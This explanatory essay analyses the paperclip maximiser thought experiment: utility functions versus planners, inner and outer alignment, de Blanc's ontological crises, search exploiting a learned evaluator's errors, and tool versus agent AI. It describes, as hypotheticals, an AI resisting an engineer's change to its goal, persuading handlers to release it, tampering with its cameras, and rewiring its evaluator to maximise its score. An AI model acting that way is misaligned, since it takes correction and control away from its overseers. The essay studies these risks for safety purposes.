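# The paperclip maximiser and the gap between an AI's utility function and its behaviour

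## The thought experiment, its origin and its terms

The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Writers on AI safety use it as their standard example of a machine that is extremely good at achieving a goal worthless to everybody else. With enough skill and no other aim, it would use up the available steel, then the rest of the Earth, then whatever matter it could reach in space. People would die because their bodies and farmland are usable matter too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote about the example in 2003, and two rather different versions are now attributed to them.

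The example usually illustrates two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal, so a very clever machine need not reach the moral conclusions that humans reach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with quite different final goals would still seek many of the same means, such as matter, energy and protection against anyone who might switch them off. Neither claim depends on paperclips. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the word carries little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The entry also gives variants in which an AI with the sole goal of eliminating cancer could achieve it by vaporising all humans, and an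 AI with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might convert all the mass it can get into computer processors.

The story gives little detail about how the machine works. One component must distinguish outcomes with many paperclips from outcomes with few. It does this by computing a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better-ranked outcomes. The component only computes these numbers. It doesn't buy steel or harm anyone, but the machine as a whole converts the planet. Engineers who train an AI face a similar gap, because they write a function to score the AI during training and then have to work out what the finished system will do. In both cases, the question is how far the function determines the whole system's behaviour.

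### The parts of the machine

Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an expected paperclip maximiser as a machine that outputs the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips existing. Once it has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one from which it expects more paperclips. A machine that overlooks options or misjudges consequences still counts, provided that it applies this rule to whatever it has worked out.

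Following that rule takes several kinds of work, and it helps to give each its own component. Sensors bring in data. A world model uses the data to describe the current situation and predict what an action would lead to. An evaluator computes the utility function. A planner proposes actions, uses the evaluator's numbers to choose one, and sends it to the motors or the network connection.

Suppose that such a machine runs a small workshop with a coil of steel wire, a bending machine and a faulty wire feed. (The workshop, here and further on, is an example invented for this report.) The cameras and counters record the state of the room. The planner generates three plans: leave everything switched off, run the bending machine as it is, or repair the feed first and then run it. It uses the world model to predict the outcome of each plan. Leaving everything off yields no paperclips, and running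 the bending machine as it is yields 1,000. The repair has an 80 per cent chance of working, in which case the workshop makes 6,000 paperclips, and a 20 per cent chance of failing, in which case output stays at 1,000.

The planner passes each predicted outcome to the evaluator, which returns its utility, in this machine the number of paperclips. The planner then weights these numbers by their probabilities and adds them up. The expected utility of an action *a* is thus the sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*), where P comes from the world model and U from the evaluator. For the repair this gives 0.8 × 6,000 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 5,000. The planner compares 0, 1,000 and 5,000, picks the highest, and starts the repair. New camera images arrive and the cycle begins again.

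The evaluator only received four descriptions of outcomes and returned four numbers. It had no information about which plan each outcome belonged to, and would have returned the same numbers if the descriptions had been of somebody else's workshop.

The function it computes can still differ in detail between designs, even when everybody would call it "about paperclips". On Arbital's fuller definition, utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. By that measure, 1,000 paperclips that last ten years have more utility than 5,000 that rust away in one (10,000 paperclip-years against 5,000). The workshop's simple count ranks the 5,000 paperclips higher.

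The world model matters just as much to what the AI does. If it wrongly predicts that the repair will wreck the bending machine, the planner will run the machine unrepaired, even though the evaluator has no fault. Keith Henson made a similar point with a more exotic example in an exchange preserved in Yudkowsky (2004), *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Henson imagined AIs several million light years apart that have to steer two galaxies around a collision. Even if the utility computation were cleanly separated from the rest of the system, he argued, the AIs would be working from different data, and both might dodge the same way, like two people meeting on a pavement. Yudkowsky did not deny the problem, but proposed that both AIs store an identical small "reference mind", feed it only the data that both could have, and let it settle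 the parts of the plan that need coordination. So even on his account, a shared utility function does not by itself make two AIs coordinate.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky suspected that Henson had in mind an algorithm, such as reinforcement on neural networks, that does not cleanly separate the model of the world from the computation of utility. Many modern systems are trained in roughly that way, and the diagram of parts may not describe them. Engineers may be unable to identify any component of such a system as the evaluator, and it is then an open question whether the network computes anything like a utility function.

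### What people call the AI's objective

The phrase "the AI's objective" can refer to at least half a dozen things, and people arguing about paperclip maximisers often switch between them.

The workshop owner's intended goal is to make enough paperclips to fill her orders, at a profit, with nobody hurt and the building still standing. She has probably never written all of that down. The stated objective is what she writes down for her engineers, "make as many paperclips as possible", which leaves out most of what she cares about. The term also covers any objective that a system gives as its own. If a user asks the finished machine what it is for, it might print a sentence about serving customers, which may or may not describe anything in the machine's workings.

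If the engineers build the machine by hand, they have to turn the sentence into code, which becomes the evaluator's function. This function might count the paperclips in the stock room at midnight. The planner uses it in every decision, so the function is part of the finished machine.

If the engineers train the machine instead, they write a training objective, the score by which the training process selects or adjusts the system (some papers call it the base objective). The score might be the number of paperclips that drop into a tray during a simulated eight-hour shift. The process typically delivers it piece by piece as reward, the number that a training process or environment returns after an action. Unlike the evaluator's function, the training objective is part of the training process, not the machine, so nothing has to compute it once training has ended.

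A trained system may have a learned objective, a goal that it represents and pursues, which some papers call the mesa-objective. It might instead consist of habits and rules of thumb with no represented goal behind them. If it does have a goal, that goal can differ from the one the training score measured.

An observer who cannot look inside a system must rely on its behavioural objective, the goal that best describes what it is seen to do. This description can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the system works internally. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* makes this distinction about the first advanced AIs. It says that if an AI can find actions that force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, it will tend to be reasonable to talk as if the AI pursues some objective, even while it is internally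 a kludge that is still sorting itself out.

The thought experiment is mostly about the top-level objective, which is what the system as a whole is organised to bring about. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called this a "top goal" or "supergoal". He observed that humans have an evolved mix of competing drives, plans and ideals, so a person's top goal is often hard to identify, and a person might not have one. A superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, may differ if its designers give it a definite, declarative goal structure with one clearly identified goal at the top, as he recommended they do.

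Outer alignment is agreement between the training objective and what the designers intend. Inner alignment is agreement between the learned objective and the training objective. Outer alignment fails if the owner wants filled orders but her engineers reward the machine for the number of paperclips it makes. Inner alignment fails if they reward it for filled orders but it learns to pursue heavy trays instead, and rewording the training objective may not fix that.

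A LessWrong essay, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, explains the same pair of terms with a man, John, who sends a request to an AI called Mary. The request can go wrong because John fails to ask for what he meant, or because Mary misunderstands it or does not care. John asks for ten paperclips and Mary produces mountains of them. He then asks for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, and she goes on producing paperclips. The second request helps locate the fault, because a machine that merely took an order too literally would have changed course when the order changed. The essay's picture is looser than the definitions above, since a request to a finished machine is not a training objective, but it makes the same division between a fault in what people specify and a fault in what the machine ends up pursuing.

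### One evaluator, four machines

In the workshop example, the three plans score 0, 1,000 and 5,000. The evaluator's code, the sensors and the world model stay the same, and only how the planner uses the scores changes.

| What the planner does with the scores | What the workshop does | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest | Repairs the feed, then runs | 5,000 |
| Takes the lowest | Stays switched off | 0 |
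| Takes the first above 900 | Runs without a repair | 1,000 |
| Prints them and stops | Nothing, unless a reader acts | 0 |

Only the planner that takes the highest score makes the machine a paperclip maximiser. A planner that takes the lowest score makes a machine that avoids paperclips and would destroy them if it had the option. If the menu also included a plan to melt down 2,000 paperclips from the stock room, which changes the count by −2,000, this machine would carry it out, while the machine that prints scores would just print a fourth line. The two machines looked alike from the outside when the menu had only three plans.

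The planner with a threshold of 900 can also choose differently depending on the order in which plans come up and the units of the scores. If the repair comes up first, the planner chooses it, just as a maximiser would. If all the scores are halved, to 0, 500 and 2,500, the plan to run without a repair no longer reaches the threshold, so the planner moves on to the repair. The planner that takes the highest score makes the same choices, including choices between gambles, if every score is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. The size of an evaluator's score therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies how the planner uses it.

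It is only a convention that higher scores are better. If we put a minus sign in front of the evaluator's function, so that 5,000 paperclips score −5,000, a planner that picks the lowest score is a perfect paperclip maximiser. When people say that a utility function gives higher numbers to better outcomes, "better" describes how a planner will use the numbers, which nobody could learn from the arithmetic alone.

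The machine that prints its scores is harmless here because nothing in it chooses what to print based on the effects of printing. A text interface alone would not guarantee this. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to release it. Such a superintelligence has a planner whose actions are sentences. If the workshop's planner chose its printouts by how many paperclips they would lead the owner to make, it would belong in the first row of the table, even if it could only print.

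LessWrong's wiki entry says of an artificial general intelligence, "If its utility function is to maximize paperclips, then it will do exactly that." As a claim about the evaluator, this is false, since three of the four machines have the paperclip function and do something else. But just before the quoted sentence, the entry describes such an intelligence as simply a goal-seeker, a maximiser of its utility function. This premise assumes a planner that does the maximising. The conclusion follows from it, so the argument depends on whether a real system would have such a planner.

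The same is true of the paperclip maximiser's best-known feature, its resistance to correction. Bostrom argued that an agent with top goal X will not rationally adopt goal Y instead if it expects the change to make X less likely, because it judges each option by its current goals. Suppose an engineer comes to the workshop to replace the evaluator with one that counts staples. The world model predicts that no paperclips will follow, the current evaluator scores that outcome 0, and a planner that takes the highest score looks for a way to keep her out. A planner that takes the lowest score has no reason to stop her, because 0 is as low as any score on the original list. The evaluator cannot protect itself in either machine, and any protection comes from a planner that treats replacing the evaluator as one more outcome to predict and score, then chooses by the old evaluator's scores.

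In the reverse case, the machine's evaluator counts money instead of paperclips, and its planner picks the plan with the highest score. Paperclips are the only way to earn money in its world, and each one brings in one cent after costs. The three plans now score $0, $10 and $50, so the machine repairs the feed. It will behave as a paperclip maximiser in every other choice too, because its score for any plan is one hundredth of the paperclip score, so both scores rank the plans in the same order. Someone who watched it for ten years could record "paperclips" as its behavioural objective and never see a decision that contradicted this.

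Then the price of wire goes up. Each paperclip now loses a fifth of a cent, so the plans score $0, −$2 and −$10, while converting the workshop to staples would earn $30. The machine that counts money converts to staples. A machine that counts paperclips would go on making 5,000 of them at a loss for as long as it could pay for the wire. The first machine switches with the same evaluator and planner as before, because making more paperclips no longer earns more money.

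The confusion can also run in the other direction. The revision history of *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, preserves an earlier version of the wiki entry. In that version, a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, manufacture them, or earn money to buy them. If it chose to earn money, it could spend years as a successful trader, and its owners would have good reason to think that money was its goal until it started buying paperclips.

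Both cases also show that a machine can go wrong in ways that are neither "outer" nor "inner". If a programmer types "lowest" instead of "highest" in the planner of a hand-built machine, it will do the opposite of what she meant, even though she made no error in the evaluator's function and no training process produced a stray goal.

### Where the example came from

The earliest use cited in discussions of the example is a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. He mentioned paperclips only in passing. He wrote that the hostile AIs that worried him would have pure computational intelligence devoted to making paperclips without end, and none of the other qualities then under discussion. He added that this looks extremely stupid to humans only because they judge it with their whole moral make-up. He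 did not explain how an AI would come to have such a goal.

Bostrom's paper appeared in a conference volume the same year and mentions paperclips twice. The first mention supports his argument that artificial minds need not share human motives. He writes that a superintelligence could have the sole goal of serving humanity, but it could equally have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. The second mention comes in a list of ways the creators of a superintelligence could fail to make it benevolent. A well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine would then convert the Earth, followed by growing regions of space, into paperclip factories. He then describes a subtler failure, a false utopia that people would now judge desirable but that turns out to have permanently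 lost something essential.

It is unclear who had the idea first. Bostrom knew Yudkowsky's work, since he cites him in the paper on two other matters, an experiment about confining an AI and the notion of a friendly top goal, but he credits nobody for the paperclips. His website gives only the year of publication, and he must have written the paper some time before it was printed. A message from March does not show which of them thought of the idea earlier, or whether one took it from the other in conversation.

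In the revision history at the Alignment Forum, the wiki entry traces the thought experiment first to Bostrom (2003), then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and finally to Yudkowsky's post to the Extropians list. Alongside these changes, Raymond Arnold, one of the editors, renamed the paperclip maximiser the "squiggle maximizer", and the goal in the definition changed from paperclips to molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. The new name was in place by April 2023.

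### Two readings of the same word

The new name came from a disagreement about the story's lesson. According to a historical note in LessWrong's entry, many people thought the story was about an AI explicitly instructed to make paperclips, and so about outer alignment, where humans fail to give the AI the correct goal. Yudkowsky has since stated that he intended a lesson about inner alignment. On his account, the humans gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes converged on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The system ends up with a utility function its makers never chose, and tiny molecules shaped roughly like paperclips happen to score highest on it per unit of matter. His longer account of how such a goal would become fixed bears on whether capable systems would have one fixed goal at all.

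In Bostrom's version, the designers give the machine the wrong goal and it carries that goal out, so anyone who could read its utility function would see the disaster coming. In Yudkowsky's version, the function the designers wrote could be harmless or even correct, and reading it would give no warning. Designers worried about the first failure have to think harder about what to specify, while those worried about the second need a way to find out what the system came to pursue, which better wording of the function will not provide.

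Yudkowsky's messages from the time do not clearly support his later account. His message of March 2003 fits either reading, since he did not explain where the goal came from. In the SL4 message of February 2004, he told Henson that anybody who wants something besides paperclips should not build a process that optimises for paperclips. Here a builder chooses the goal, which is closer to Bostrom's version.

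The best support comes from the end of that year. Yudkowsky (2004), *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Justin Corwin, a fellow member of the list who wanted a conservative way to tell investors what AI was likely to do. Yudkowsky said that it would turn the solar system into paperclips, and that getting it to do something for humans would take more work. The paperclips stand for the default result when people build a self-improving AI without first solving the problem of safety; no one in the exchange had asked an AI to make them. In the same message he renounced his former plan of throwing "cool-seeming algorithms at the problem", and held that a safe design may use only algorithms whose workings its designers understand. This is consistent with what he later said he had meant. But the message dates from 21 months after the first post,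 and it does not describe a goal that drifts away from the one its designers gave.

The wiki's editors seem to have noticed the difficulty. When Arnold first added the historical note, Arnold wrote without qualification that the original lesson was about inner alignment failure. The next revision at the Alignment Forum presented this as something Yudkowsky "has since stated".

Bostrom's text does not fit its assigned reading perfectly either. Nobody in it instructs the machine to make paperclips, and the "big mistake in designing its goal system" could be either a badly chosen goal or a faulty mechanism that turns a well-chosen goal into a bad one. The paper also describes no training, whereas outer and inner alignment are both defined by reference to a training objective. Applying these later terms to texts from 2003 is reasonable for sorting the versions, but it is a weak basis for claims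 about what either man had in mind.

Several LessWrong users objected to the renaming because they saw the paperclip maximiser and the squiggle maximiser as distinct ideas. They argued that literal paperclip maximisation, as people normally understand it, is not an instance of squiggle maximisation, and that a shared origin would not determine what the term means now. They therefore considered it a mistake to relabel old posts, because those posts discussed the paperclip maximiser in the form it had actually taken, which has its own lessons. One objector added that the squiggle version is a theory about what an AI would end up doing, so it needs an argument for squiggles in particular, whereas the paperclip version is only a teaching story that nobody expects to come true.

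The objection holds up well. Designers can specify the wrong goal, and a system can arrive at a goal that nobody specified; showing that one of these happens is no evidence against the other. Yudkowsky is the authority on what he meant in 2003, but Bostrom's published argument rests on its own premises, so Yudkowsky's intention is no reason to revise it. Bostrom's wording also gives no reason to doubt that a system can arrive at a goal nobody specified. Yudkowsky has since written that he is only guessing that the squiggles would be small and simple, and that nothing else in his argument depends on this guess. His main point is that the thing produced has no value, even on a very broad-minded view of value.

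In everyday use the term has become looser than either version. According to a reader's comment under Arbital's entry, people who warn that an AI will "become a paperclip maximizer" often mean that it will have a goal that is more complex than making paperclips but doesn't quite match human preferences. They expect it to pursue that goal hard enough that the resulting world is worth as little to humans as one full of paperclips.

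## Building the part that counts paperclips

The workshop's evaluator received a description of each outcome, such as "6,000 paperclips", and returned the number in it. For a real room full of steel, somebody still has to write the code that produces that number. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), a blog post on how advanced AI will get its goals, gives a short program for a machine like the paperclip maximiser, which the post calls a "wrapper mind". The program follows the same cycle as the workshop's machine, from reading the sensors to executing the plan with the top score. One line scores a predicted outcome by calling a function named "utility_function", but the post never gives the code for that function. It argues that probably nobody could write that code for goals of any complexity.

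The post states that it has no proof of this. Instead, it works through an attempt to write the function for paperclips and shows where the attempt fails. The function's output is easy to specify because it is just a number. The input could be either the machine's sensor data or its internal description of the world.

### Scoring what the cameras see

Suppose the evaluator counts the paperclips in camera images. Its designers must know in advance what success looks like through a camera. This is easy for one tray, but according to the post, they probably don't know what success looks like when the goal is as many paperclips as possible anywhere the machine could ever reach.

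Paperclips out of view also add nothing to the score. Suppose 1,000 paperclips lie in a tray under the workshop's only camera, and the machine scores one point for each paperclip in view, once a minute. If it keeps the camera on the tray for an hour, it scores 60,000 points. To repair the wire feed and make more paperclips, it has to turn the camera away for 55 minutes and score nothing. It then sees 6,000 paperclips for the last five minutes, which earns 30,000 points. A planner that looks one hour ahead will therefore keep the camera on the tray and leave the wire feed unrepaired.

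The post's conclusion that such a machine would spend all its time staring at paperclips is too strong. Over an eight-hour shift, staring earns 480,000 points and the repair earns 2,550,000, so a planner with a longer horizon would do the repair. It would still be an odd paperclip maximiser, because paperclips in a closed stock room would earn it nothing and it would have a reason to stop the owner from shipping any to a customer.

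Changing the sensors does more damage. If engineers put a second camera over the same tray, the count doubles though no paperclips have been made. If they swap the camera for one that sees infrared, code that recognised paperclips by their glint may find none. According to the post, an advanced machine is likely to add sensors, improve them and take some offline for maintenance, and any of these changes could break a function written for the original set. Images can also show paperclips that do not exist, so it may be easier for a planner to tamper with the camera than to make paperclips from wire.

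### Scoring the machine's own model

The evaluator could read the world model instead. The model can record 5,000 paperclips behind a closed door, so the count no longer drops when the camera turns away. The evaluator would also keep working with new sensors, as long as the machine learns to connect their readings to the same model.

But the evaluator now depends on how the model is organised. Suppose the evaluator's code reads a variable in the model for the number of paperclips. As the machine keeps learning, it may find that it predicts breakages better by representing the room as steel under varying stress, with no separate objects. The variable then either disappears or stays in memory without being updated, in which case the evaluator scores every plan using an outdated count. According to the post, even if the model eventually stopped changing, designers who wanted to specify the utility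 function at the start would have to understand the internal representations of a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

De Blanc (2011) had already studied this failure in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" to mean the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces that model and its utility function has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so the agent has no obvious way to score outcomes.

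Defining utility over the agent's inputs alone avoids the crisis, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. It therefore doesn't fit well as the 2022 post's standard example of a machine with a built-in function over states of the world. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, for which any such signal is only a proxy, and because the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

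His own method keeps the old utility function and translates the new model back into the old one. Let U give the utility of each state in the old model, and let φ map each new state to an old one. The utility of a new state *x* is then U(φ(*x*)). Where the match is uncertain, φ gives probabilities over several old states, and the new state's utility is the average of their utilities weighted by those probabilities.

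De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its utility function assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to the other locations. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

To find φ, the program also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both maps until either model can be used in place of the other. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of a step there and translates the result back, which should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. The program measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another,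 and gradually changes the maps to reduce the total, without using the labels on the states.

The table gives the best map from ten runs, with rounded figures. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc did not try, which is to stand at the third of the four old locations.

| New location | Matching old location | Utility, goal at the right end | Utility, goal at old location 3 |
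|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which is what de Blanc thought most plausible. The other goal is less clear because old location 3 was both the third from the left and one step short of the right end, and these are different places in the longer corridor. The map assigns full utility to the place one step short of the end. If the designers had meant "third from the left", the agent would stop one location too far along, and neither model contains the information needed to correct this.

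De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would improve on it. It works only for models with a finite number of states, requires the agent's sensors and motors to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. Runs from different starting points also settled on different maps. For a paperclip maximiser, the match would be far looser than between two corridors, because a model of separate objects and a model of stresses in steel may have little structure in common. After a change of model, two machines with the same utility function and planner could behave differently because they had translated the function differently.

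### Learning the evaluator from examples

Hand-written evaluators work where the world is small and its rules are fixed. In chess and Go, as the post notes, anybody can program a test for who has won, and no discovery will change what the board is. Even there, a planner has to score positions in the middle of a game, before anyone has won. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did this with hand-written rules about pieces and positions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a neural network that had learned to estimate how good a position was, though such estimates can be wrong.

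According to the post, designers of more general machines will probably train the evaluator too. People or the environment supply examples, each pairing a state of the world with its utility. Training adjusts the evaluator until its outputs match the examples, after which it can also score states that nobody has scored. In the workshop, an inspector might score 10,000 trays, and nobody would have to define a paperclip.

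Engineers can correct a learned evaluator's misunderstandings after the machine is in use by giving it more examples. Neural networks also handle concepts with fuzzy boundaries fairly well. The post argues that a learned evaluator should cope with new situations about as well as the rest of the machine, because both would be networks of the same kind.

The evaluator has to change as the world model changes, though, or it will be scoring concepts that the machine no longer uses. If it keeps learning while the machine is operating, its standards can drift. The post describes an agent that starts out bad at its task and gets hardly any reward. Its evaluator may learn that everything is always bad, including actions that would have worked, so the agent sticks with the bad actions it knows. A long run of success can have the opposite effect. The evaluator then predicts high reward even for bad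 states, and performance declines.

### What a search does to small errors

Suppose every available plan would produce 100 paperclips. The learned evaluator's score for each plan has a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and independent of the errors for other plans. About two thirds of the scores then fall between 90 and 110, and the average over all plans is 100, the correct value.

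But the planner picks the plan with the highest score. About one plan in ten has an error above 13, one in a thousand has an error above 31, and one in a million has an error above 47. The highest score therefore averages about 115 among 10 plans, 132 among 1,000, and 149 among 1,000,000, while the true value of the chosen plan is 100 each time. According to the post, the planner "effectively acts as an adversary to the reward model". It can do this without any hostility, just by picking the highest score.

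If the plans differ in true value, the search finds good plans as well as lucky errors. The right-hand half of this table assumes that true values are also normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Plans compared | Best score, all plans worth 100 | True value | Best score, values vary | True value of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 100 | 122 | 111 |
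| 1,000 | 132 | 100 | 146 | 123 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 | 100 | 169 | 134 |

In this second case, half of the apparent gain is real. Searching through a million plans is worthwhile, even though the owner gets 134 paperclips rather than the 169 the machine predicted.

Search does harm when the evaluator's largest errors are bigger than any real difference between plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would fill the tray with wire offcuts. The inspector's examples contained no offcuts, so the evaluator gives these worthless scraps 500 points. A planner that compares 10 plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan. With 1,000 plans, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. With a million, the planner will find about a hundred and choose one of them. The same evaluator works well with a weak planner but fails completely with a strong one, so a successful test with the weak planner is little evidence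 that the evaluator will work after an upgrade.

Designers can restrain the search. The post mentions penalising a planner for moving away from an earlier way of acting without these faults. The planner could also pick at random from the best-scoring tenth of the plans, a method called quantilisation. The chance of choosing offcuts is then about one in a thousand, however many plans the machine compares, but the average plan it chooses would actually make about 112 paperclips, compared with the 134 that a full search of a million plans would find if there were no offcuts.

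### Incoherent action or a bizarre goal

*AGI will have learnt reward models* argues that if a strong planner does push a learned evaluator into its errors, the winning plans will be fitted to noise in the evaluator. The machine's actions would then be incoherent and would not add up to the pursuit of some alien goal. This view is fairly reassuring, because it implies that the evaluator's accuracy limits how much the machine can achieve. A machine that searched too hard would undermine its own plans before it could do much to the planet.

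A commenter on LessWrong called this optimism unfounded. Decisions that are optimal for a utility function are coherent by that function's standard, however bizarre the function is. An evaluator that "breaks" still returns numbers, and the planner still uses them to choose, so the machine would competently pursue something nobody intended. The commenter cited AIXI as proof that this is possible in theory, since it consistently pursues a function that depends only on its inputs. The commenter conceded that a utility function might be so discontinuous that the agent would behave erratically.

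That concession seems crucial. In the offcuts example, the error is broad and stable. Any tray of offcuts scores highly today and will still do so next year, so the machine can plan for offcuts, buy wire for them and cut it more efficiently every month. Suppose instead that the error depended on tiny details, such as the exact angle of each paperclip in the tray. Small changes in the available options would then completely change which one scored highest. The machine might spend the morning laying paperclips out in a spiral and the afternoon sweeping them into a heap. The commenter would be right that it was maximising a fixed function throughout, but it would not accumulate much. According to the post, the evaluator will probably also keep learning, in which case there may be no fixed function for the machine to pursue coherently.

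It also matters whether the error is in the world model or the evaluator. According to the post, a planner with a perfect evaluator still exploits errors in its world model in the same way. But if the model predicts that a plan will yield 6,000 paperclips and the machine gets only 1,000, it has evidence that the model needs correcting. With the offcuts, everything goes as predicted and the evaluator scores the real tray as highly as the imagined one, so the machine gets no sign of a mistake unless a person provides one. Evaluator errors can therefore persist for a long time, which favours the commenter's view. The post's answer could still hold for a particular evaluator with very jagged errors, but it is a poor basis for safety.

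### Calculating without acting

The workshop machine that prints its scores and stops resembles a serious proposal. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky and de Blanc both worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he objected that the institute took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent driven by a central utility function. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler made a related complaint, that studies of superintelligence usually borrow an idealised model of human decision makers.

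Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky said that agents and tools both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and some alternatives. He considered it a category error to describe such a tool as "wanting" something, and saw no reason to expect it to deceive anybody.

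His tool also searches for plans and picks a winner, so it too tends to favour plans it has overrated. If a tool lists the ten best-looking of a million plans that are all truly worth 100, it will typically have overrated every one of them by more than 40. With a tool, however, someone reads the plans and can object. *Tools versus agents*, a post that restates the proposal, describes an AI that has to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing all humans and curing all diseases. A reader would reject the first immediately, but might miss a less obvious fault in another plan.

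The proposal grew out of an exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, replied that a short "master" program could turn such a system into an agent. The program would repeatedly query the system for the best data to send over the internet to reach some goal, such as minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send the data. Karnofsky agreed that a powerful predictor would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, though he worried more about its human users than about such a program. Developers now routinely use a loop like Tallinn's to make agents out of language models, which by themselves only return text. Software in the loop carries out the commands in the text.

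Tallinn also argued that nearly every AI system has parts whose explicit goal is to "maximize X". He asked what a question-answering system with powerful subsystems would do with a really hard problem, and how its designers could guarantee that its work towards an answer had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky found this argument unconvincing except for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data. His tool would assess a fixed list of possible actions using fixed data. This seems a fair reply for the program he described. A subroutine that picks the best of several calculations can only pick from the options it has, which don't include buying more computers. The reply is weaker if the designers let the system gather data or write new programs for itself, which they may well do to make it more useful.

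Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky later in 2012. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* lists among his main points that tool AI is nontrivial, and that it is not obvious people should or will build general AI this way. On the second point, he noted that plenty of software acts without asking anyone. For example, a computer reallocates its memory and a car's stability control engages without first showing a suggestion on a screen.

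Yudkowsky's objection to the tool's safety concerned its report. Reporting takes one line in the program that Karnofsky sketched for Tallinn, just as scoring does in the 2022 post, but Yudkowsky argued that this line hides a hard problem. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that is supposed to cure cancer, the user may be unable to check it. The designers could require explanations that the user will understand, but the tool would then have to predict what the user would believe after reading each possible explanation and choose one on that basis. It would then be like a workshop planner that chooses its printouts for their effect on the owner.

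*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, extends the worry to systems that only answer questions. Their answers might steer users towards easy and useless questions. As in de Blanc's problem, the meaning of a rule such as "stay inside the box" could also change as the system's concepts change.

Yudkowsky's argument does not show that every tool is an agent. Google Maps draws its route in a format its programmers fixed in advance, and no part of it compares maps by what drivers will do after seeing them. The pressure to build a reporting step that plans its words is greatest when the plans it reports are too complicated for people to check, and those are also the plans for which people would most want a superhuman planner.

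The bare evaluator does less than any of these tools, since it neither compares possible scores nor predicts what the planner will do with them. If engineers wrote its code by hand, they can confirm this by reading the code, and the evaluator then doesn't aim at paperclips in any sense. A learned evaluator is harder to check. The engineers know which examples they used and where its output goes, but they named it "evaluator" for its job in the machine and can't learn from the name how the network computes its scores. To have an aim of its own, the network would have to choose scores for their effect on the planner's decisions. It doesn't need to do this to score trays accurately, but engineers could rule it out only by examining the network.

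## Maximising paperclips or maximising the score

The workshop's planner gives the evaluator a description of each predicted outcome and picks the plan with the highest score. A programmer could instead build a planner that predicts the number the evaluator will output after each plan and picks the plan with the highest predicted number. The two planners nearly always pick the same plan, because making 5,000 paperclips normally leads the evaluator to output 5,000.

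The two planners evaluate a plan to rewire the evaluator so that it always outputs 1,000,000 differently. The workshop's planner uses the current evaluator to score the predicted result, which is a room with no new paperclips, and gets 0. The other planner predicts that the rewired evaluator will output 1,000,000, so it starts rewiring. In this sense, the workshop's machine maximises paperclips and the other maximises its score, even if their evaluators are identical.

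Writers who discuss the goals of advanced AI often assume the workshop's kind of planner. In a note, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* excludes agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, because such an agent might hijack its own reward function. The paper is about machines whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs.

### Three rules and one choice

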